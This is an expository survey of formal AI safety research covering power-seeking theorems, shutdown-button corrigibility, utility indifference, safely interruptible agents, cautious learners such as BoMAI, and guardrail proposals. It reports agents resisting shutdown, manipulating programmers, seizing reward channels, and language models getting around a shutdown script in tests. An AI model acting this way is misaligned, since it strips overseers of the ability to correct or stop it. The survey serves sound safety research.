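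Whether the agent types the command depends on how it calculates the value of the future:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then.
- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on playing as it does now, whatever it does to its program.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account that a rewritten program will play differently.

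Suppose the agent wins 60% of its games now. After the rewrite it would win 5%, because every move would seem equally good. The three agents would value the next game as follows:

| Agent | Program unchanged | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Ignorant | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Realistic | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may ruin its program by accident. Only the realistic agent refuses.

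Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by its original utility function. An agent that acts optimally today will reject any policy that would make a worse choice after some observation, because every observation has some chance of occurring and so the policy has a lower expected utility. Tomorrow's policy is therefore optimal too, and the same argument applies to each day after that. The agent may still rewrite itself when two policies are equally good, for instance to run faster. In 2012 Bill Hibbard had proved only that *some* optimal policy doesn't modify itself, which doesn't rule out other optimal policies that do harm.

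The weakest assumption is that the agent knows exactly what each rewrite will do, which is unrealistic if it is designing a smarter successor. The theorem also does not cover other kinds of cheating. For example, an agent whose utility depends on the reported result could alter the chess program to report a win without changing its own program.

The theorem also holds for bad goals, and a realistic agent that has such goals will resist its designers' attempts to correct them. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent meant to learn its values from people may prefer to rewrite itself so that it stops learning.

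### Why most goals favour staying on

Omohundro's robot resisted being unplugged because its goal was to win at chess. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked how many other goals would have the same effect. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. The agent's actions determine the probability of each move, and a reward function assigns each state a number.

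A simple example is a robot with three states: workshop, garden and off. It starts in the workshop, and it can stay in either place, walk between them, or switch itself off from either. Once off, it stays off. If it maximises its long-run average reward, it goes to the state with the highest reward and remains there. There are six ways to distribute rewards of 9, 5 and 2 among the three states, and "off" gets the 9 in two of them. The robot therefore switches itself off in a third of the cases and stays on in the rest. The same proportions hold for any three different rewards.

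The general proof also works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes "off" the best state, swapping the rewards of "off" and the garden makes the garden best. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has its own partner that favours staying on, so those that favour shutdown can never be the majority. The more places the robot can settle in, the less often shutdown is best. With 999 such places, "off" would be best in one case out of 1,000. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while a living player can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

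Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

> POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, if each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number below 1. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent has no control over it. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1 and the agent becomes very patient. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. For a very patient robot, the workshop has a power of about 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

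More power does not always make an option better for most goals. Turner and colleagues built a small environment in which the more powerful of two options was optimal with probability one third, because for most goals it was a detour.

### Objections to counting goals

The theorems concern optimal policies, which Turner and colleagues warned that trained agents rarely have. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to any way of deciding that depends only on the expected utility of the outcomes, such as merely choosing better outcomes more often than worse ones. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the theory to trained policies "insofar as" they optimise the reward they were trained on. That is a strong assumption, because an agent can score well in training while having learned to pursue something else.

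In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to deal with trained agents directly. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its behaviour in training. Since training puts no limit on the rewards of states the agent has never visited, the swapping argument works again for those states. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that, under this assumption, an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes could just as well steal an albino one. Language models do apply what they learn to similar cases, so the assumption describes them badly.

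A deeper problem is that the count depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces "off" with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If we split "off" into ten such states in the example above, the robot has 12 states, and the best one is in Dreamland in ten cases out of twelve. The theorem would then imply that most reward functions favour counting sheep for ever. If real agents behaved this way, designers could get rid of a dangerous one by offering it Dreamland. But if the prediction is bad because a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, the original count is no better evidence about shutdown.

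This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast. It does not affect Omohundro's simpler point that a robot with a particular job usually can't do it while switched off. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) likewise finds some truth in the idea that many goals favour power, but argues that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He thinks the idea predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

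The theorems also don't show that such an agent would harm people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would take resources from others, and Thorstad notes that an agent could equally want power, as Turner and colleagues define it, to save the whales.

Some trained models do resist shutdown. In a test that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the script in 88% to 95% of runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, o3 got around it in 2% of runs and GPT-5 in none, but Grok 4 still did so in 72%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Since the models had been told to solve the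 problems, the results may reflect conflicting instructions more than a general tendency to seek power.

### Making an agent indifferent to its off switch

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had already tried to design an agent without an incentive to resist. They call an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or helps people's attempts to correct it, and they took a shutdown button as the simplest case. The programmers have a utility function for normal work, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another for shutting down safely, U_S. They want to combine the two so that the agent meets five requirements:

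1. It shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get somebody else to do so.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

Penalties for deception did not seem promising. An agent with a reason to deceive its programmers would look for tricks that the penalty did not cover, and Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to build a system that searches for such tricks at all.

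In their model the agent acts, sees whether somebody has pressed the shutdown button, and acts again. The simplest design gives the agent a fixed amount of utility for shutting down. Suppose that finishing the job is worth 10, the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button, and the agent can talk them out of it by losing 1 unit of utility. If shutdown is worth 4, leaving the programmers alone is worth 7 on average and talking them out of it is worth 9, so the agent manipulates them. If shutdown is worth 20, the agent will try to get somebody to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Setting the value of shutdown at exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only while the job is worth 10. If the agent wins a lottery and can suddenly achieve much more, that value is too low again.

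*Utility indifference*, a technique of Stuart Armstrong's, adjusts the payment automatically. If somebody presses the button, the agent receives U_S plus a correction f, which depends on its first action a₁:

> f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]

The first term compensates the agent for the work it can no longer do, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. When we average U_S + f, the two U_S terms cancel and leave E[U_N | not pressed; a₁]. The agent expects the same utility if nobody presses the button, so it gains nothing by making a press more or less likely. Once somebody has pressed the button, the agent can no longer change f. It can only increase U_S, which it does by shutting down.

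### How indifference fails

Soares and colleagues showed that this agent still violates three of their requirements. Until somebody presses the button, it behaves exactly like an agent that maximises U_N and is certain that nobody ever will, so it has no reason to prepare for shutdown. In the paper's example, the agent writes software for heavy construction machinery. If making the machines obey shutdown commands takes even a second of extra work, the agent leaves this out, however large the penalty in U_S for machines that keep running, because the correction f offsets the expected penalty.

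The agent may also use the button to avoid bad news. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can just watch the coin, or it can build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

- If it watches, the coin is fair whether or not anybody presses the button, so E[U_N | not pressed] is 5.
- If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] is 10.

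The agent builds the arm, although this doesn't make heads more likely. An agent that can't reach its own button might instead commit to doing something destructive whenever it is disappointed, so that people will switch it off.

Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about the unpressed button might solve the coin problem. The machinery problem seemed harder to them because the requirements themselves conflict. Before a press, the agent is supposed to pursue only U_N (the fifth requirement), but also to sacrifice an unspecified amount of U_N to keep shutdown working (the fourth).

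They also called it unrealistic to assume that the programmers already have U_S. For example, if the agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every crane at once could endanger people nearby, but taking the building down safely could keep part of the agent running for days. They concluded that even this small problem was "wide-open".

### Later work on the five requirements

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can make an agent that maximises its total reward meet all five requirements throughout a certain class of decision problems. In this class, the agent can, among other things, shut itself down or permanently replace its rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any normal reward. The proof does not exclude a reward function that works for one particular problem, or a design that keeps several kinds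 of reward separate.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for converting any goal into one that makes an agent accept updates. Unlike the off-switch game, an earlier result, the method does not require the agent to be already trying to do what a human wants. It also works for agents that know they are part of the world, which are a problem for some versions of indifference.

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general theorem about resistance to shutdown. Under six assumptions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed. Thorstad questions the assumption that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button. He gives the example of his dog, which would prefer to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. He argues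 that an agent could also care about obeying a request to shut down, or take the request as evidence that carrying on would be harmful. This is plausible for an agent that already cares what people want, but Soares and colleagues wanted a safeguard for agents whose programmers got their goals wrong, and those agents may not care what people want.

Thornley himself proposes giving agents no preference between runs of different lengths. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way in 2026. The agents collect coins in a small grid, which also contains a button that postpones shutdown. The training encourages them to collect as many coins as possible for whatever length of run they get, and to choose each length equally often. The team measured the second aim with −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. This is highest when all lengths are equally likely. The agents came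 close to the best possible scores on both aims.

Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities. If a run lasts five steps when the agent presses the button and two when it does not, the agent will choose the short run half the time, even if the long one offers a thousand times as many coins. Some loss of this kind seems unavoidable, since an agent that always took the extra coins would have a reason to postpone its shutdown. Because of this loss, the agent meets the fifth requirement only in a weakened form. The evidence so far also comes from training runs in small grids, so it is not a proof about trained agents in general.

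### Interrupting an agent while it learns

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied agents that learn by trial and error while people repeatedly interrupt them. Such an agent might learn to avoid the interruptions.

Their example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for bringing one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. If each job takes equally long, the average reward for working outside is 1 without interruptions but only 0.5 with them. The robot therefore learns to stay inside, although its owners consider the outdoor work more important. A robot could learn to disable its off switch by the same process.

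Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy. When the operator presses the button, a fixed "interruption policy", such as stopping immediately, takes over. They call a learning agent *safely interruptible* if it still learns, in the limit, to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Such an agent has no reason to prevent or seek interruptions.

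Whether an agent has this property depends on details of how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table with an estimated value for every action in every state. After each step, they move the latest estimate a little towards a target, which consists of the reward just received plus γ times a value for the next state:

- Q-learning uses the value of the *best* action in the next state.
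- Sarsa uses the value of the action that the agent *actually takes* there.

Suppose the robot has just gone outside in the rain, where carrying a box is worth 1, and the operator forces it to stop, which is worth 0. If we ignore γ, Q-learning moves its estimate for going outside towards 1, because its update doesn't depend on which action came next. Sarsa moves its estimate towards 0. Over many wet and dry days, Sarsa's estimate settles around 0.5, so the robot stays inside and sorts boxes, which is worth 0.6.

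Interruptions affect which experiences Q-learning collects, but its estimates still converge to the right values if it keeps trying every action in every state. Orseau and Armstrong used this to prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible. Sarsa is not, but a slightly modified version called Safe-Sarsa is. When the operator interrupts, Safe-Sarsa calculates its target with an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the operator forced.

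Because the robot must keep trying every action, the button has to fail sometimes. If the operator stopped the robot every time it rained, the robot would never find out what outdoor work is worth in the rain. The proof lets the probability that a press works approach 100%, but only gradually, for example as 1 − c/log t after t steps. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, the button would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller c makes failures rarer but gives the robot fewer chances to learn. The problem disappears if the robot has finished learning before anyone relies on the button, because interruptions can't change a fixed policy.

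The proof for Q-learning also assumes a finite number of states, each of which the robot can reach from every other, so no mistake is permanent. Orseau and Armstrong therefore proved a second result about an uncomputable agent that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment, including those where mistakes are permanent. They present it as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist being shut down. The counterexample is valid, but the guarantee is weak because the agent's average shortfall only has to shrink to zero in the limit.

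Both results assume that the designers have written the correct reward function. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether the approach would work for policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's policy directly instead of learning the values of actions. Developers now use such methods to train language models.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" also leaves scheduled interruptions to future work. If a warehouse closes at 2 a.m. every night, the robot should put down whatever it is carrying shortly before then. But a safely interruptible robot acts as if it will never be interrupted again, so it will still be carrying its load at 2 a.m.

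## Theorems about cautious learning in idealised agents

An agent can act optimally in the limit even if it caused irreversible harm while learning. Orseau and Armstrong compared their uncomputable agent, at every step, with the best it could still do from its present position. By that standard, a robot stuck in a pit is acting optimally if nothing it could do now would help. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Vanessa Kosoy studied how an agent could learn without making such irreversible mistakes, and each of their designs relies on help from people.

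### AIXI and the danger of learning

Hutter's AIXI treats every program that could have produced its observations and rewards as a hypothesis about the world. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. After every observation, AIXI lowers the weight of programs that predicted it badly. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward across all the hypotheses.

Theorems about such agents usually assume *realisability*, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. AIXI considers so many hypotheses that it meets this assumption as long as some program could simulate the world, using random numbers if necessary.

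AIXI is uncomputable, and it would be unsafe even if somebody could run it. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) argue that AIXI would eventually seek power over the outside world to control its own reward. If a person typed its rewards on a keyboard, for example, AIXI could collect more by seizing the keyboard and keeping everyone away from it than by doing its task.

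Learning is dangerous when some mistakes can't be undone. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions. One gives a reward of 1 every time, and the other leads to a state with no reward for ever, which Kosoy calls a *trap*. If the agent doesn't know which action is which, its first choice is a guess, however clever it is. Learning is usually measured by *regret*, the difference between the expected reward of the best policy and that of the agent. In this example, every learner has a large regret in at least one of the two possible worlds.

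Most earlier guarantees assumed there were no traps or allowed the learner to fall into them repeatedly during training. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every environment cannot be safe, because it explores so thoroughly that in a dangerous world something eventually destroys or disables it.

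### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter tried to remove the agent's reason for seizing power. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room and works in episodes:

1. A human operator enters, and the door locks.
2. BoMAI prints text on a screen. The operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. BoMAI maximises only the total reward for this episode.
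3. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer first ends the episode, with a reward of 0 for every remaining step.
4. Only then does the door open.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each with a reward of at most 1, and after 40 of them BoMAI could persuade the operator to go out and put it in charge of a bank. The operator's leaving would end the episode, so BoMAI's total reward could not exceed 40, while carrying on with the task could bring up to 100. Anything that happens outside comes too late to affect that total, so power over the outside world is useless to BoMAI, even if it knows exactly how to get it.

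This argument has a gap, because the computer stores the rewards in its memory. BoMAI might model its reward as whatever number ends up in a certain memory cell, which someone outside could change later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this model fits the past as well as the true one does, so no evidence counts against it.

Cohen and colleagues therefore multiplied each hypothesis's starting weight by β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the number of memory cells the hypothesis may use to predict events during an episode. A true model can represent the outside world as frozen until the door opens, so it needs only enough memory for the room. A hypothesis in which the outside world affects the current episode's rewards needs memory for that world too. If this takes 20 more cells and β is one half, the hypothesis's starting weight is reduced by a further factor of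 about a million.

They proved that as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless hypotheses approaches one. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate dangerous hypothesis needs more memory than the true one. This assumption is plausible, but their evidence for it is thin: among programs that did well on a standard set of learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory.

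BoMAI explores by letting a human mentor choose its actions for a whole episode, and it does so more often when it expects to learn more. The probability of such episodes falls to zero, and in the limit BoMAI's reward is at least as high as the mentor's.

The theorem gives no number of episodes after which BoMAI is harmless. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early that an open door means no more reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there. That is reasonable, but they didn't prove it. BoMAI also has a reason to give answers that convince the operator, even if they are wrong. Cohen and colleagues think people can fix this by trial and error, since BoMAI gains nothing from causing harm outside the room. Yet an operator who leaves the room with a convincing but wrong cancer treatment could still kill patients.

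### An agent that assumes the worst

Without a sealed room, an agent has to be careful about what it does to the world. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that plans for the worst plausible case. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks its hypotheses about the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a share β of its belief.
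2. It works out how badly each policy could do under any of these hypotheses, and picks the policy whose worst case is best.
3. It draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do there.
4. If the mentor's result beats its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero, it lets the mentor choose the action.

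Suppose the agent runs a greenhouse and can use either the old fertiliser or a new one. It has two hypotheses, and the table gives the average future reward under each.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Old fertiliser | New fertiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new fertiliser works | 90% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The new fertiliser kills the plants | 10% | 0.6 | 0 |

An agent that maximises expected reward uses the new fertiliser, which yields 0.81 on average. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.8 also uses it, because the more probable hypothesis has more than 80% of the agent's belief and is the only one it has to consider. With β = 0.95, the agent has to consider both hypotheses. It then uses the old fertiliser, which has a worst-case reward of 0.6, compared with 0 for the new one.

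Now suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would use the new fertiliser. Nine times out of ten, it draws the hypothesis that the fertiliser works and expects the mentor to get 0.9, which is 0.3 more than its own worst case. If the random margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, it is below 0.3 in 15% of cases. The agent therefore hands over with a probability of 0.9 × 0.15, or 13.5%. The mentor may then kill the plants by using the new fertiliser, but if they thrive, the agent can drop the second hypothesis and use the fertiliser too.

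Cohen and Hutter proved two guarantees. One is about performance: in the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help approaches zero. The other is about events that have never happened before. For any such event E within a broad class, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own action is at least

> 1 − (1 − β)/w_E

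Here w_E is the starting weight of the "doom hypothesis" for E, which agrees with the true environment until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Because of this agreement, no observation before E lowers the doom hypothesis's weight relative to the truth. If β is high enough to keep the doom hypothesis among those considered, any action that causes E has a worst case of zero reward, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

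The designers don't need to describe E or even think of it, whereas Weld and Etzioni's planner needed a list of harms. The mentor has to avoid causing E but doesn't need to recognise it as dangerous. The guarantee also covers the agent's whole life instead of applying only in the limit.

The guarantee requires a very high β. If w_E is one in a million, 99% certainty requires β = 0.99999999. If the shortest program for the doom hypothesis has 1,000 bits and the hypothesis has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, β needs more than 300 nines. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, which can raise the weights of the true environment and its doom hypotheses. But the doom hypothesis for a disaster that takes another 30 bits to describe would still have only about a billionth of the true environment's weight.

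Since the agent can't tell whether something new would be good or bad, a β that high would also discourage it from being the first to do something useful. It can still outperform its mentor in familiar situations. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter expect a 99% pessimistic agent to outperform people because people often miss patterns that are at least 99% likely to be real, but this argument is informal.

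### An advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy wanted a bound on the agent's losses over a finite period. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent either acts itself or lets an advisor act and sees what the advisor did. The advisor must be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that reduces what the agent can achieve in the long run, and that in every state it has at least a small probability, ε, of choosing the best action.

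The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. It picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and for a while follows the policy that is best under that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because a sane advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor. It updates its beliefs as it watches the advisor, and deletes any hypothesis whose probability falls too low.

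The bound depends on the horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on the number of delegations grows only tenfold, and the bound on the average loss per step falls to a tenth. An advisor could therefore supervise a long-lived agent with little work. Kosoy's agent might still delete the true hypothesis by mistake and fall into a trap, but the bound on loss includes the expected loss from this.

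The bound is weak for realistic numbers. It contains a factor of at least N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so with 100 hypotheses the factor is at least 1,000. The average loss can never exceed 1, so if we set the theorem's unspecified constant to 1, the bound is uninformative until the horizon passes a trillion steps, which is about 32,000 years at one step per second. The agent also has to know the horizon in advance.

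### Assumptions that would fail

| Design | The true environment must be | Computation needed | People must | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoMAI | computable, and modelled with less memory than its dangerous rivals | unlimited | keep the room sealed | after an unknown number of episodes |
| Pessimistic agent | in a large class of computable worlds | unlimited | never cause the disaster while mentoring | for life (safety); in the limit (performance) |
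| Delegative learner | on a finite list, with finitely many states | finite, but grows with the list | never enter a trap, and sometimes act optimally | over a long horizon fixed in advance |

Kosoy's condition would fail in surgery, one of the applications she mentions, because real advisors make fatal mistakes. Cohen and Hutter require less of the mentor, who only has to avoid the disaster in question. The sealed room would fail because most people want AI agents that can use the internet.

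Realisability, the assumption that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment, is hard to satisfy with limited computation. The largest classes of hypotheses almost certainly contain the truth, but no machine can search them. A real machine is a small part of the world and has no room for an exact model of it, so any list short enough to search almost certainly omits the truth. If the true environment is missing from the pessimistic agent's list, the list may contain no accurate doom hypothesis either, and the proof no longer applies.

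Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is an attempt to do without exact hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a *set* of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst one in the set. For example, a stallholder might assume only that the chance of rain each day is between 30% and 50%. An outdoor stall that earns £100 on dry days and nothing on wet ones would average £50 a day in the worst case, so the stallholder prefers an indoor stall that always earns £60. The truth only has to lie within one of the sets, so a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open.

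In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy proved that when a learner of this kind chooses repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs, its total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends such bounds to more general decisions. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), agents of this type also do better than standard ones in the worst case. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) examines whether their choices can be computed efficiently in the simplest settings.

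### Asking for help without an ideal agent

Other researchers kept the mentor but replaced the very large class of hypotheses with assumptions from ordinary learning theory. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) define the payoff of each round as the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, and multiply the payoffs to get the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. They proved that, in general, an algorithm must either ask the mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless, their algorithm's regret and its rate of asking both approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

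This limit is stronger than the one Orseau and Armstrong used. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that the total regret over all rounds has to shrink as the planned period gets longer, not just the average per round. An agent that meets this standard avoids catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor, so it still needs a good mentor.

### Why imitation is not enough

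In current practice, developers of language models first train a base model to imitate human text, then improve it by reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. This penalty, called *KL divergence*, is high if the new model often does things that were very unlikely under the base model. If people would never do something terrible, a model that stays close to an imitation of people might seem safe.

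Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this fails for an ideal Bayesian imitator. Any hypothesis about how people behave can be altered by adding the clause "but after event E, do whatever maximises reward". If E has never happened, the altered hypothesis fits the data as well as the original, so the imitator has to give it some weight. An agent can then wait for E and pursue reward without restraint. The upper bound on its penalty depends on the length of the program needed for the added clause, not on how safely people behaved or how much data the imitator saw. The doom hypothesis uses the same construction, which here works against safety.

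They also ran an experiment in which Mixtral, an open language model, played a teacher and was rewarded when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. They allowed it a total penalty of 10 or 20 units per conversation. Ten units are roughly enough to adopt a habit to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 22,000. With 20 units, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. GPT-3.5 judged the base model's conversations better in 89% of comparisons with this teacher. The models were too weak to test the theorem itself, but as in its proof, the teacher incurred a single penalty for switching to a simple habit and almost none for keeping to it.

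The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. If one hypothesis gives two actions 70% and 30%, and another gives them 40% and 60%, the imitator gives them 40% and 30%. It asks for help in the remaining 30% of cases. With high probability, an agent that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the real people. Cohen and colleagues don't know how to build such an imitator efficiently. Several neural networks could stand in for the plausible hypotheses, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks might all overlook the same danger.

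### Cautious predictors as guardrails

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to use similar caution to check another system's actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), he, Cohen and colleagues describe a guardrail that checks each action against every sufficiently plausible theory of the world, and blocks it if the risk of harm under any of them is above a set limit. If the threshold for "plausible" is low enough, with high probability the true risk never exceeds the highest estimate among these theories. This again requires the true theory to have some probability from the start.

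They tested the idea on an agent that chose among ten options and got a reward each time, but "exploded" if the reward was too high. With a very low threshold for plausibility, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely exploded and earned little. With a high threshold, it blocked little and the agent exploded often. With thresholds in between, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averaged over the theories. Even a guardrail that knew the true risks let many agents explode when it allowed a 10% risk per step, since 25 such steps together carry a 93% risk.

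Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among six open problems. Another is that a real guardrail would be a neural network with errors, and the agent might learn to find them.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, an organisation in Montreal that, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, had $40 million from philanthropic backers. Its "Scientist AI" is supposed to estimate the probability of statements without having goals of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose two main precautions. The first is to mark most text in the training data as something somebody said rather than as fact, so that the predictor can explain human goals without adopting them. The second is never to reward a prediction during training for its effects on the world, because a predictor rewarded for frightening investors, for instance,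 might forecast a crash in order to cause one.

Their main theorem is about what training produces rather than about one ideal agent. Under its assumptions, training is unlikely to yield a predictor that causes serious harm despite a guardrail. Such a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few possible predictors do this and that nothing in training favours them.

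Much depends on that rarity, which Bengio and colleagues support with arguments about the number of possible predictors, as Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter supported their assumption about memory with an intuition about rooms. The bound also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data, or harm done by people using an honest predictor. Bengio and colleagues specify what a program for separating facts from claims in the training data must do, but they have not written it.

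## "Provably beneficial" AI: learning what people want

Cohen, Hutter and Kosoy's agents are uncertain about the world, but they assume that the reward they collect is what people want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and lead author of a widely used AI textbook, wanted machines to be uncertain about the goal as well. He hoped to prove that people would be better off with such a machine than without it.

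### The trouble with fixed objectives

In most AI research, people give a machine an objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this the "standard model" and considers it a mistake, because people can rarely write down everything they care about. For example, if designers reward a vacuum robot for each bit of dirt it picks up, its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes how social media algorithms that select content to get as many clicks as possible can learn to change users so that their clicks become easier to predict.

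Russell did not expect proven constraints to solve this. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he compares devising them to writing a tax law without loopholes when the tax evaders are superintelligent. The comparison would also apply to Omohundro's plan.

According to a 2020 article in Quanta Magazine, Russell's alternative began on the Paris metro in 2014. He was learning a choral piece on his way to a rehearsal when it occurred to him that the purpose of AI should be the overall quality of human experience. A machine would need a way to find out what that was. Some months later, a conversation with the philosopher Nick Bostrom led him back to *inverse reinforcement learning*, a method he had introduced in 1998 that infers the reward behind a person's behaviour.

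Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) condenses the approach into three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

"Behaviour" includes requests, commands and even doing nothing. The first principle does not make survival one of the machine's goals. The second is the unusual one, because AI researchers had long allowed for uncertainty about the state of the world but not about the objective.

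### A game with a hidden goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that inverse reinforcement learning has two flaws as a way of giving a robot goals. First, a robot that watches its owner make coffee might end up wanting coffee itself. Second, the method assumes that the owner acts as if nobody were watching. An owner who wanted the robot to learn would show it where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

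Their remedy, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), is a game between a human and a robot. Later papers call such games "assistance games". A CIRL game consists of:

- a set S of states of the world
- a set of actions for the human, A_H, and another for the robot, A_R
- the probability T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) of each next state s′, given the present state and both actions
- a set Θ of possible preferences, of which the true one, θ, stays fixed and is visible only to the human
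- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players receive
- the probabilities P₀(s, θ) of each starting state and preference, which both players know
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and then see what the other chose. The robot can base its choices on past states and actions, but not on θ or the rewards. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the shared rewards, the best pair of policies is the one that maximises

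> E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ...]

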